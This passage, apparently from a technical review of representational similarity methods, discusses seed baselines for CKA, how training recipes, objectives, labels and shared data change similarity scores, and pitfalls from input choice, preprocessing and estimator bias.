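Some patterns barely change from one seed to another. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 14-layer language model under four conditions, with three seeds for each. They calculated CKA between every pair of layers within each model, which gives a table of how similar its layers are. Across seeds, these tables correlated above 0.99, and their entries differed by an average of 0.014 to 0.020.

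In three of the conditions, the models had trained on formal data first, and the seeds apparently shared the weights from that stage. Those shared weights are not the main reason for the agreement, though, because the models that started from entirely random weights agreed just as well. Cheng and colleagues measured how each network is organized by depth. Two runs can both change sharply between layers 5 and 6 and still arrange the same sentences differently within layer 6. High agreement between such tables is therefore compatible with a low CKA between the runs, and it can't serve as a baseline for comparing two models.

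Within a single layer, the distances between categories can also be more stable across seeds than the distances between individual images. Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for the 100 images in each of their ten categories and compared the distances between these averages across seeds. In the final layer of the less consistent network, the agreement between seeds was 88 per cent for the category averages and 44 per cent for the individual images. Averaging did not explain the gap, because averages of randomly chosen images agreed less well than the category averages.

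Training a network to classify images forces it to separate cats from trucks, but constrains much less where it places one cat relative to other cats. When Mehrer and colleagues compared individual images, the layers that separated the categories best differed most between seeds. A measure or set of inputs that emphasizes broad categories can therefore give baseline scores that are high and fall in a narrow range, even if comparing individual images shows large differences between the same networks.

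Language models can also be stable on a coarse measure but not on a finer one. The Pythia runs have similar accuracy but choose different answers to individual questions, and the city models have similar losses but different maps. If a researcher wants to claim that two released models group the same photographs as neighbours, the baseline must also compare the neighbours of individual photographs.

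### When only one copy of a model exists

Most released models come in a single copy, and retraining them is usually too expensive. A researcher can instead borrow a baseline from the closest family that has several seeds. For language models, van der Wal and colleagues list these options alongside their own:

| Family | Runs that differ in seed | Saved stages of training |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 of one size | Final models, plus 28 earlier stages for five runs |
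| GPT-2 replications | 10, divided between 124 and 355 million parameters | 600 per run |
| PolyPythias | 10 at each of five sizes, including the original Pythia runs | 154 per run |

For small image classifiers, it is often practical to train new runs.

The closest family is the one most similar in architecture and objective, then in size, data and recipe. The researcher should download its checkpoints and compute new scores with the chosen probe inputs and similarity measure. Copying a score from a paper is risky because the score can depend heavily on the measure. In the final layer of one of Mehrer and colleagues' networks, agreement between seeds was 44 per cent with correlation distance and 74 per cent with Euclidean distance, even though the networks and images were the same.

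If the family has fewer layers than the released models, the researcher also has to decide which layers correspond. Matching them by relative depth is reasonable, but the neighbouring layers are worth including because stability can change quickly with depth.

*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* uses networks that were available in only one copy each to predict the activity of neurons in area V4 of a monkey's visual cortex. It acknowledges that the networks' seeds could matter, and borrows evidence of consistency from the AlexNet results of Mehrer and colleagues, in which agreement between seeds was above 0.95 at the layer that best predicted the V4 neurons. It also compares groups of tasks, so no conclusion depends on a single network. Borrowing the AlexNet result assumes that the other networks are as consistent as AlexNet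 at similar depths. This is plausible for early and middle layers, but nobody has tested it for these networks.

A researcher who borrows a baseline should state the assumption behind it, for example, "We assume that seed variation in model A is no greater than in the 410-million-parameter Pythia runs." The researcher should also use a wider range of scores than the borrowed one. There is no established rule for how much wider, but the researcher can measure the baseline in two or three model families and at neighbouring layers, then use the lowest and highest scores from all of them.

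If changing the seed affects small models more than large ones, as it does for the predictions of the Pythia family, a baseline from small models will overstate the seed variation in a large one. The researcher may then miss a real difference but is less likely to report a false one. If the baseline models instead vary less across seeds than the models being compared, the researcher is more likely to report a false difference.

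It also helps to calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the range of 0.74 to 0.88 in the invented example came from another model family. Its lowest score is 0.075 below the mean of 0.815. A released pair that scores 0.70 is 0.115 below the mean. Seed variation only about 1.5 times as large as in that family could explain this score, so the difference remains doubtful. A pair that scores 0.60 is 0.215 below the mean, which the seed could account for only if its effect were almost three times as large in the released models, or if their average similarity between seeds were much lower.

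## How much recipe, objective and data change the score

Two released models differ in their seeds and usually in much else. To find out what the recipe, the objective or the training data contributes, researchers train networks that differ in one of these on purpose. They can then compare the result with networks that differ only in seed. If A and B are two versions of the setting under study, and A′ and B′ are second runs with new seeds, the effect of the setting on a similarity score S is

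effect = ½ [ S(A, A′) + S(B, B′) ] − S(A, B)

Suppose two runs with recipe A score 0.90 against each other, two runs with recipe B score 0.80, and a run with A scores 0.79 against a run with B. The two same-recipe scores average 0.85, so the change of recipe accounts for a drop of 0.06. Someone who saw only the 0.79 might attribute the full 0.21 gap from 1 to the recipe. Many experiments report only some of these three scores, and several measure something other than the similarity of activations.

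### What a training recipe contains

*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) compares eight ways of training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, including three that it introduces. Accuracy ranges from 75.3 to 80.4 per cent, even though the architecture is the same. The table gives some of the settings for four of the eight.

| Setting | PyTorch | DeiT | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 90 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
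| Batch size | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | AdamW | LAMB | LAMB |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Label smoothing | None | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |
| Mixup (blending two images) | None | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
| Accuracy | 76.1% | 78.4% | 80.4% | 79.8% |

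The PyTorch recipe and A1 differ in at least fifteen settings. Besides those in the table, these include the learning-rate schedule, its warm-up, several kinds of image augmentation and the numerical precision. Even A1 and A2, which come from the same paper, differ in four settings. If a PyTorch ResNet-50 and an A1 ResNet-50 have a low CKA, even careful statistics will not show which of these differences is responsible.

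The two recipes use different objectives, so comparing the recipes also compares the objectives. Ordinary cross-entropy makes the 1,000 classes compete for one label, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Researchers also can't always change one setting and keep the rest fixed. Wightman and colleagues had difficulty getting training to converge when they combined binary cross-entropy with SGD, the older optimizer, so it may be hard to train two models that differ only in optimizer.

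"ResNet Strikes Back" also reports results for the A2 recipe trained with 100 seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points, so differences between seeds can't explain a four-point gap between recipes. The study did not compare activations, so it doesn't show what CKA score to expect between models that differ only in seed.

### Many ResNets with varied training

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019) made an early attempt to relate differences in training to differences inside the network in *Paradox in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 104 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch, varying the batch size, initial weights, learning rate, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation. They made another 225 by fine-tuning those networks for ten more epochs, mostly with different image distortions. For each of the 53,956 pairs among the 329 networks, they matched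 the filters in corresponding layers and correlated their weights. They also correlated the two networks' accuracies under eight distortions, such as blur and noise.

The two comparisons often gave different results. One pair of models had weights that were 99 per cent similar but accuracy profiles with no correlation, while another had weights only 16 per cent similar and accuracy profiles that matched almost perfectly. The near-identical weights presumably belong to related models, since a short fine-tune changes the weights very little. If so, the experiment shows that changing the augmentation late in training can alter how noise affects a network's accuracy while keeping its weights close to its ancestor's. It doesn't show how much the hidden activations changed.

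Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in training. The training methods included unusual augmentation, adversarial training, contrastive learning followed by a supervised output layer, and newer recipes from Wightman's team and PyTorch. None of the networks used outside data or had even small architectural changes, such as a different activation function. One measure was shape bias, the fraction of correct answers that follow the shape when an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. The network trained with the A3 recipe from *ResNet strikes back* scored 0.13 and the one trained with PyTorch's newer recipe scored 0.17, compared with 0.96 for people.

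Earlier studies had found correlations between such biases and performance on new kinds of images, but many of these disappeared when all the models had the same architecture, probably because architecture had influenced both. Trends among adversarially trained networks often differed from those among the other networks, so a result from one family of recipes may not hold for another. The study compares behaviour, not activations, but its checkpoints are public, so anyone could run CKA on them, with a seed baseline for at least some of the recipes.

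A measure based on behaviour also suggests that moderate changes to the recipe matter less than changes of architecture. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) counts two networks as similar if small perturbations designed to fool one also fool the other. Across 69 architectures, changing the initial weights, learning rate or weight decay altered this similarity less than changing the architecture did. The result applies only to the range of learning rates and weight decays tested, so it doesn't cover a larger change such as moving from PyTorch's recipe to A1, which also changes the augmentation, optimizer and loss.

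The 2026 experiments by Bali's team on AdamW and by Shi's team on weight decay measured how well runs of the same recipe agree. They give S(A, A′) and S(B, B′) but not S(A, B), the score between networks trained with different recipes. Two recipes might each produce very consistent networks and still lead to different representations.

### Adversarial training brings architectures closer

Adversarial training is a change of recipe that makes networks with different architectures more alike. It trains a network on images with small perturbations chosen to make it fail, so that the network learns to resist them.

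Comparing two networks on ordinary photographs can make them look more alike than they are, because features often appear together. One network may recognize dogs by their fur and another by their ears, but most photographs of dogs show both, so the two networks group the dogs in the same way. To avoid this problem, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, used image inversion to construct images that isolate the features one network uses, and compared the networks on those images.

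According to *a better index of similarity*, a summary of the work, nine architectures trained on ImageNet had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary validation images and a much lower one on the inverted images. But as an architecture became more robust to attack, its similarity to every other architecture rose. The rise appeared with several measures, so the inversion technique alone did not cause it.

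A smaller experiment with a different measure supports this. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tests whether changes to an image that have little effect on one network's representation also have little effect on the other's. The study trained two ResNets and two VGG networks (an older convolutional design without residual connections) on CIFAR-10, each with two seeds, both normally and adversarially, and compared the layers just before the output. Normally trained ResNets shared many invariances with each other. A normally trained ResNet and an adversarially trained one shared fewer. When both networks were trained adversarially, even a ResNet and a VGG network shared many.

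So a training recipe can raise or lower the score. Adversarial training can lower it when only one network in a pair receives it, and raise it when both do. If two released models are both robust, a high score between them may come from their shared adversarial training and not from a general tendency of networks to converge. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) re-examines the claim by Jones's team, so it is relevant to anyone relying on this link.

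### Objectives mostly change the last layers

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) made the cleanest comparison of objectives because it kept the labels and changed only the loss. It trained ResNet-50 networks with different classification losses and computed CKA between their layers. The two networks in every pair started from different random weights, so pairs in which both used softmax, the standard loss, give a baseline for how much the seed alone changes CKA.

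The loss made little difference through most of the network. From about block 13 of 16 onward, a pair of networks trained with different losses scored consistently lower than a pair trained with softmax. The proportion of active units also differed between losses in these late layers.

A change from supervised to self-supervised learning also shows up mainly in the final layers. In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from three random starts with class labels and three with SimCLR, a contrastive self-supervised method.

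The researchers looked separately at the correction that each residual block computes and at the running total after the block adds it. The corrections were similar in the very early layers and then became quite different. The running totals stayed similar through the middle of the network and diverged rapidly in the last group of blocks. They could be similar in the middle partly because each total still contains everything that earlier blocks contributed. The result of comparing two ResNets therefore depends on whether the activations are recorded before or after the addition.

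To examine the last layers, Grigg and colleagues also passed two altered versions of the same test images through each network and calculated CKA between the results. In SimCLR networks this score rose with depth, most of all near the end, so the networks were learning to ignore the alterations. Supervised networks did not show this pattern, and their last layers moved quickly towards the arrangement of the class labels. In both kinds of network, a linear classifier separated the classes increasingly well with depth. Two late layers can therefore be equally good for classification and still have a low CKA with each other.

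The SimCLR and supervised networks differed in more than their objective. SimCLR training lasted 1,300 passes through the data with batches of 4,096, and supervised training lasted 300 passes with batches of 8,192. The image augmentation also differed, and it is hard to match because the alterations are part of what SimCLR learns from. Differences in labels or augmentation don't confound the experiment with classification losses, which also found late divergence. The objective is therefore probably the main cause in both studies, although longer training may explain some of the gap between SimCLR and supervised networks.

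Both papers are several years old and used ResNets. In newer experiments by Shi's team, even networks trained with two closely related contrastive losses gave the same images different neighbours.

### From a new seed to a new dataset

In a larger study, *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) ranked the effects of seed, recipe, architecture, objective and data. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with other networks, grouped by how their training differed. The 82 models included 51 with other hyperparameters, 17 with other architectures, two with another learning framework such as SimCLR, and 12 trained on other large datasets. For most comparisons they used only models with 74 to 78 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, so that differences in accuracy would not be mistaken for differences between types of model.

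"No One Representation to Rule Them All: Overlapping Features of Training Methods" mainly measured error inconsistency, the share of test images that exactly one of two models classifies correctly. It was lowest when the models differed only in random seed, and it rose when they differed in hyperparameters, architecture, training framework and dataset, in that order. CLIP did better on human-made objects, and a ResNet did better on nature.

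They tested the representations more directly by joining the final-layer features of two models and ranking the combined features from most to least diverse. Then they counted how many features a linear classifier needed to reach 76 per cent accuracy. If two models capture different information, a few top-ranked features should be enough.

| How the second model differs | Features needed, on average |
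|---|---|
| New seed only | 2,304 |
| Hyperparameters | 2,057 |
| Architecture | 1,392 |
| Dataset | 512 |

Compared with the baseline figure for a new seed, the hyperparameters had a small effect and the change labelled "dataset" had a very large one. This order is suggestive, but the categories can combine several factors. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point out that a new architecture often comes with new hyperparameters, and that the models with the most inconsistent errors tend to change both the objective and the data. CLIP, for example, differs from the ResNet in its images, its captions and its loss. The 512 may also partly reflect better features, since a model trained on a huge dataset could need fewer of them even if it resembled the ResNet closely. The study is good evidence that many differences matter more than a few, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset.

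### The same images with different labels

Changing the labels while keeping every image the same can move CKA almost from the bottom of its scale. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, built a set of artificial images that each contain a shape and a digit in some colour. There are eight shapes, ten digits and ten colours. They trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on these images at three levels of agreement between the labels:

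- At level 1, one network learned the shape and the other the digit.
- At level 2, each network learned two attributes, and they had one in common.
- At level 3, both learned all three attributes.

A straight line fitted to the results gives a CKA of about 0.01 for level 1, 0.33 for level 2 and 0.65 for level 3. We would expect a value near zero if each network kept only the attribute it needed. The first would then give all circles the same vector, whatever their digit, and the second would give all sevens the same vector, whatever their shape. If every combination of shape and digit is also equally common, no unit in one network's layer correlates with any unit in the other's, and CKA is exactly zero.

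The effect also appeared on images unlike the training set. From level 1 to level 3, the fitted CKA rose from 0.10 to 0.44 on CIFAR-10, from 0.08 to 0.28 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and from 0.21 to 0.61 on the house numbers of SVHN. The lines fitted these points less closely.

However, the labels also became finer as they became more alike, going from eight or ten classes at level 1 to 800 at level 3. A network that must tell 800 classes apart has to keep more information about each image, and this alone might make two networks more similar. At level 3 the networks have the same task, so 0.65 is a seed baseline for that task. There is no matching baseline for two networks that both learned only the shape. If they also scored 0.65, the mismatch between labels would explain the whole difference. A much lower score would mean that the mismatch has a smaller effect than it appears to,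 and a much higher score would mean that it has a larger one.

### Sharing training examples

To test whether common training examples make models more alike, Li and colleagues made two training sets from one dataset and varied the share α of examples they had in common, from none (α = 0) to all (α = 1). They split each class the same way, so both networks always learned every class, and they kept the amount of data fixed. For each setting, they trained ten pairs of image networks or six pairs of text networks.

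The next table gives the endpoints of the fitted lines in the May 2025 version of the paper. R² is the share of the variation in CKA that the line explains. NanoGPT is a small language model, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses and reconstructs images.

| Model and training data | Inputs for the comparison | CKA at α = 0 | CKA at α = 1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
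| | MNIST | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| | SVHN | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| | MNIST | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| | SVHN | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| NanoGPT, Shakespeare | Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| | TinyStories | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| | WikiText | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| VAE, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

Two networks at α = 1 have the same architecture, recipe and data, so their score is the seed baseline. For CIFAR-100, this CKA is only 0.57. Removing every shared example lowers it by 0.12, to 0.45. Almost four fifths of the gap between 0.45 and a perfect score is present even when the data are identical, so a CKA of 0.45 between two networks with separate training sets is mostly due to the seed.

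On familiar images, the scores nevertheless followed α very closely. On unfamiliar ones, they were higher overall but followed α much less closely, especially for TinyImageNet networks on MNIST. The autoencoders' scores began at 0.99, so they could hardly rise. Li and colleagues also suspect that their autoencoder was too small to learn rich representations. Under either explanation, the flat line is poor evidence that common data don't matter for autoencoders in general.

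The experiment covers only overlap between samples of the same kind of data. Even at α = 0, both networks learned from photographs of the same hundred classes, collected in the same way. Two released models might have trained on similar material with no files in common, or might share one source and differ in all the others, and the 0.12 does not apply to either case.

Another experiment increased the overlap between the two networks' classes, which made their tasks and their data more alike at the same time. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the fitted CKA rose from 0.41 to 0.70 on MNIST images but fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100 images. The same pairs of networks would support opposite conclusions, depending on the test images. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the larger range of activations in networks with more classes in common. A larger range alone can't be the reason, because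 CKA ignores overall scale.

A later version of the paper, retitled *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* for the 2026 ICML conference, extends the tests to large language models and diffusion models, which generate images. It concludes more cautiously that sharing data and tasks is associated with higher similarity in many settings, clearly for image or text classification but more weakly for language generation. The weaker trend matters when comparing chatbots, since they seem the most likely to have web text in common. The new version also reports that attacks on one vision model work better on another when their representations are more similar.

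### Three types of image and the human brain

Raugel and colleagues built eight models around DINOv3, Meta's self-supervised vision transformer, and compared each with recordings of human brain activity. Three of the models differ only in whether they learned from everyday photographs, satellite pictures or microscope pictures of cells.

The brain data came from two public collections. In one, functional MRI recorded blood flow in the brains of eight people while they looked at 10,000 natural scenes each. In the other, sensors recorded the magnetic fields of brain activity in four people while they saw 22,500 pictures. The main measure, the encoding score, uses a linear map from the model's activations to the brain's responses, fitted on some of the pictures. The score is the correlation between the map's predictions and the real responses on the rest. Two other scores measure whether early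 layers match early visual areas and early moments of the response, and late layers match later ones.

Training on each of the three types of image improved these scores, but the model trained on everyday photographs finished significantly higher than the other two on every score. The difference appeared both in the first visual area of the cortex and in a prefrontal region. Models from the same family with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, all trained on 1.7 billion photographs, had average encoding scores from 0.096 to 0.107. In an analysis of the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the average rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 at the end, and half of that rise came in about the first 2 per cent of training. The averages are low because they include parts of the brain that respond little to pictures. The best single location reached 0.45.

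The paper describes no repeated runs with new seeds, so its significance tests can't separate the effect of image type from random variation between training runs. The difference between image types would probably hold up across seeds, since microscope pictures and holiday photographs have little in common. The differences between neighbouring model sizes might not, because they are small (0.105 and 0.107 for the two largest of the four).

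The test pictures also favour the photograph model, because the volunteers looked at everyday scenes, which resemble its training images but not those of the other two models. Raugel and colleagues suggest that the photograph model scores highest because it was trained on the kind of images human brains receive. It may also score highest because it was the only one of the three tested on images similar to its training data. Separating these explanations would require recordings of people looking at satellite or microscope images.

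The brain scores also don't measure how similar the three models are to one another, because two models can predict the same brain equally well using different features. Computing CKA between the photograph model and the satellite model, with a second run of each, would measure their similarity directly.

### The effects side by side

| Factor | Study | Models | Size of effect | Layers affected |
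|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, weight decay | *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* | Retrained copies, set beside 69 architectures | Smaller than a change of architecture | Whole network, judged by its errors |
| Hyperparameters | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues | ResNet-50 variants | 2,057 features needed, against 2,304 for a new seed | Final features only |
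| Adversarial training | *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* | Two ResNets, two VGGs | Different architectures come to share many invariances | Layer before the output |
| Classification loss | *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* | ResNet-50 | CKA falls below the seed baseline | Last third |
| Supervised or contrastive learning | Grigg and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Running totals diverge rapidly | Last group of blocks |
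| Labels on identical images | Li and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CKA of 0.01 for different labels, 0.65 for the same | Final features only |
| Common training examples | Li and colleagues | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | CKA of 0.45 with none, 0.57 with all | Final features only |
| Type of image | Raugel and colleagues | Three DINOv3 models | Photographs give the highest brain scores | Reported by brain region |

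The table can't be read as a ranking from labels at the top to learning rate at the bottom, because its rows use different units. There is no way to convert 247 fewer features into a change in CKA, or a correlation with brain activity into a count of shared invariances. Where two rows both use CKA, the images and seed baselines differ. Several studies also looked only at the final features, where changes of objective show up most strongly. Measuring only those features would make the objective seem more important than averaging over all layers would.

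There is no common unit for comparing the size of a change in labels with the size of a change in images. Switching from shape labels to digit labels replaces the whole task and moves CKA by 0.64. Switching from one sample of CIFAR-100 to another replaces the photographs but keeps the kinds of objects they show, and it moves CKA by 0.12. A milder change of labels or a more drastic change of images could make the image effect the larger one.

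Li and colleagues tried to get around this with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the degree of overlap and the CKA score was 0.36 for common data, 0.57 for common labels and 0.75 when both increased together. But this measures how reliably the score follows the overlap, not how much the score changes, so a factor that always moved CKA by exactly 0.01 could have very high mutual information. The three figures also come from different datasets, with different mixtures of networks. A fair ranking would need one family of networks in which every factor varies, with the same layers, inputs and measure, and it would still hold only for the amounts of change that the researchers chose.

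## Ruling out effects of the inputs, the layers and the measure

A researcher comparing two checkpoints has to choose which inputs to use, how to prepare them, which layers to compare and how to score the comparison. Each choice can raise or lower the score, so the researcher has to check them all before attributing a difference to training history. The choice of test images alone can reverse a trend, as it did when Li and colleagues gave pairs of networks more classes in common.

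### Preparing the inputs

Different checkpoints expect inputs in different formats. The 2026 challenge of Re-Align, a workshop on comparing representations, used about 141 vision models, with image sizes from 160 to 1,024 pixels. One task was to find the 20 models most similar to one another. The winning entry, Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* (2026), calculated average CKA at two image resolutions. At one resolution, a group of ResNet-type networks scored 0.70 and a group of small convolutional networks scored 0.68. At the other, the ResNet-type networks scored 0.63 and the small networks scored 0.65, which reversed their order. A group of vision transformers fell from 0.49 to 0.39.

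Researchers describing two models as people use them should give each model its own preprocessing, but claims about the models' training require that both receive the same image content. Where the models' cropping differs, as it does for torchvision's two ResNet-50 weight sets, the researcher can crop every photograph once, then resize the crop to the size each model expects. Each model should always use its own colour normalization, because other values would give it inputs unlike those it was trained on.

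Each language model has to keep its own tokenizer, because it has vectors only for its own word fragments. The comparison can still use the same texts for both models and the same rule for combining the fragments' vectors into one row, such as averaging them or taking the last. Long texts need to be cut to a length that fits both models, so that neither processes text missing from the other's input.

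A mismatch in input format usually lowers the similarity score. Researchers can measure this effect by comparing a model's representations under its own preprocessing with the same model's representations under the other model's preprocessing. If this comparison scores 0.98, the format can hardly explain a score of 0.70 between the two models, but if it scores 0.75, the format could explain most of the shortfall.

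### Choosing the inputs

The choice of inputs can matter more than the effect under study. Khaous and Wisniewski could measure this for vowels because phonetics places each vowel on a plane defined by two resonances of the vocal tract. They found that pretrained speech models reproduce this arrangement better than simple features of the sound spectrum do, by 0.0545 in rank correlation. They also repeated the comparison on 500 random sets of five English vowel categories. The gap differed by 0.146 on average between two such sets, more than two and a half times the effect. Allowing only sets with vowels spread out as they are in real languages removed just a fifth of this variation.

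Using more categories barely changed the average gap, which moved by 0.005 between 5 and 28 categories, but it made the rankings more stable. For the 16 trained models and spectral baselines, the rankings from two random sets of categories correlated at 0.31 with 5 categories per set, 0.84 with 14 and 0.92 with 20.

The results also depend on how finely the researcher divides the categories. Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so coarse categories made the weak ones look relatively better. Discarding very short vowels also changed the result. In Polish, raising the minimum length from zero to 100 milliseconds moved the gap from −0.047 to −0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski tried to predict such distortions by comparing the sounds they kept with those they discarded, but this failed, and only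 recomputing the scores revealed the distortions.

These figures come from comparing models with an acoustic reference, using averages over many recordings of each vowel. For direct comparisons between image models, the best evidence on input sets is *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024). Ciernik and colleagues calculated CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, then correlated the scores between datasets and found an average correlation of 0.756. A pair that is relatively similar on one dataset therefore tends to be relatively similar on others, but its score changes from one dataset to another. Pairs with middling scores varied most, and images of aircraft or medical scans gave patterns unlike those from almost any other dataset.

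Broad categories tend to raise the score. Suppose a set of photographs shows dogs, cars and furniture. A model's representation is then the sum of two parts,

X = M + W

where M contains the average for each photograph's category and W contains each photograph's deviation from that average. Any competent classifier separates dogs from cars, so M takes up much of the variance in both models and brings their scores together. If every photograph belongs to one category, all rows of M are identical. Centring removes them, and CKA depends only on W.

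Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* (2026) used this reasoning to win another task in the challenge, which was to find 1,000 images that the models represent as differently as possible. The entry used only photographs of dogs and their wild relatives, and the average CKA across the models was 0.446. The restriction doesn't account for the whole result, because the entry also searched 6,250 such photographs for those on which 25 of the models disagreed most. Some categorical signal also remains under the restriction, because ImageNet treats each of the 118 dog breeds as a separate class and classifiers trained on it learn to separate them. *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026), which presents the same results, therefore overstates the effect when it describes the restriction as removing the categorical signal entirely.

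A mixed image set is suitable for testing whether two models share broad categories, and a single-category set for testing whether they represent individual photographs similarly. Using both shows at which of these levels the models differ, provided the researcher also measures the seed baseline on each set.

Inputs can also lower a score by carrying too little information. This happens when a researcher compares an image model with a language model by giving one a photograph and the other a single caption, which may mention only part of the scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the observed score is a product:

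observed CKA = CKA* · A_x · A_y

Here CKA* is the similarity between the two models' average representations of each scene. A_x and A_y lie between 0 and 1 and measure how reliably one photograph or one caption identifies its scene. If CKA* is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the observed score is 0.34. Averaging each model's representation over several photographs or captions of the same scene brings the reliabilities closer to 1, so if the score then rises a lot, unreliable inputs were lowering it.

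### Similarity that was already in the inputs

Two photographs with blue skies have similar pixels, and their representations will probably still be similar after the first few layers of any network, even an untrained one. This raises the similarity score between the networks being compared. Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two random networks by adding different random noise to every weight of a pretrained ResNet-18 (*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, 2022). On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the CKA between their first layers was 0.99, while a pretrained ResNet-18 and a fine-tuned copy scored only 0.95.

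Their correction starts with K₀, a table of the inner products between the input images themselves. From each network's own table K, they subtract the multiple of K₀ that fits it best:

K′ = K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K₀, K⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and summing the products. They adjust K′ slightly to make it a valid table of inner products again, then calculate CKA from it. This deconfounded CKA was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the pretrained and fine-tuned pair, the order one would expect.

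The example is extreme because it uses the first layer and so few images that another bias probably raised the scores too. In a larger test on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, Cui and colleagues checked whether pairs of networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10, scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth blocks, ordinary CKA could not distinguish any of the 50 trained pairs from random ones, while deconfounded CKA distinguished all of them. From the fifth block onward, neither version could.

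Correcting for the similarity of the inputs may also remove agreement that the networks learned. If two networks have both learned to group images by colour, their agreement will overlap with the similarity of the pixels, and the correction will remove part of it. It is therefore best to report both the corrected and uncorrected scores, along with the score between untrained copies of the two architectures.

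### Too few inputs for the width of the layer

Even unrelated representations can have a high CKA if the layers are wide and the inputs are few. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two matrices of independent random numbers, with n rows and with p₁ and p₂ columns:

CKA ≈ √( p₁/(p₁ + n + 1) · p₂/(p₂ + n + 1) )

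This comes to 0.54 for 1,000 photographs and layers of 768 and 2,048 units, and falls to 0.11 with 10,000 photographs. The bias is smaller for trained networks, because most of their variance lies in fewer directions. If each layer effectively used only 25 dimensions, the bias with 1,000 photographs would be about 0.02.

The bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables of inner products. A diagonal entry is an input's inner product with itself, so it is never negative. The products of diagonal entries therefore add up even for unrelated models, while the products of off-diagonal entries tend to cancel out. Debiased CKA uses an estimate that leaves out the diagonals. Its value can range from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for unrelated representations.

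Murphy and colleagues demonstrated this bias by comparing two image networks with recordings of people's brain activity. They shuffled the brain data so that each response was paired with the wrong picture. With magnetoencephalography, ordinary CKA was just as high after shuffling as before. Debiased CKA was zero in both cases, so the apparent agreement did not depend on the pictures. With functional MRI, debiased CKA showed a small amount of real agreement that disappeared after shuffling.

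Noise can make the bias worse. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that random noise in language models' representations raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA. This is probably because noise spreads the variance over more directions, which has the same effect as widening the layer.

Debiased CKA is a better default than ordinary CKA, although *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) cautions that the correction does not remove every statistical bias. Using more inputs also helps. Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately on a dataset the size of ImageNet. A researcher with fewer inputs can compute the score on half of them and then on all of them. If the score is noticeably lower on the full set, the sample is probably too small.

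### A few inputs that dominate the score

CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, and a handful of inputs can create such a direction. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) found this in very deep or wide networks trained on small datasets. A few images produced much larger activations than the rest and determined the largest principal component through many consecutive layers. These images had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed.

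Within a single network, the dominant images make many layers look nearly identical. Between two networks, they make the score too low if each network has its own set, and would make it too high if both shared the same set. In three training runs, removing the 10 per cent most dominant images eliminated the block of near-identical layers, and in one run removing 1 per cent was enough.

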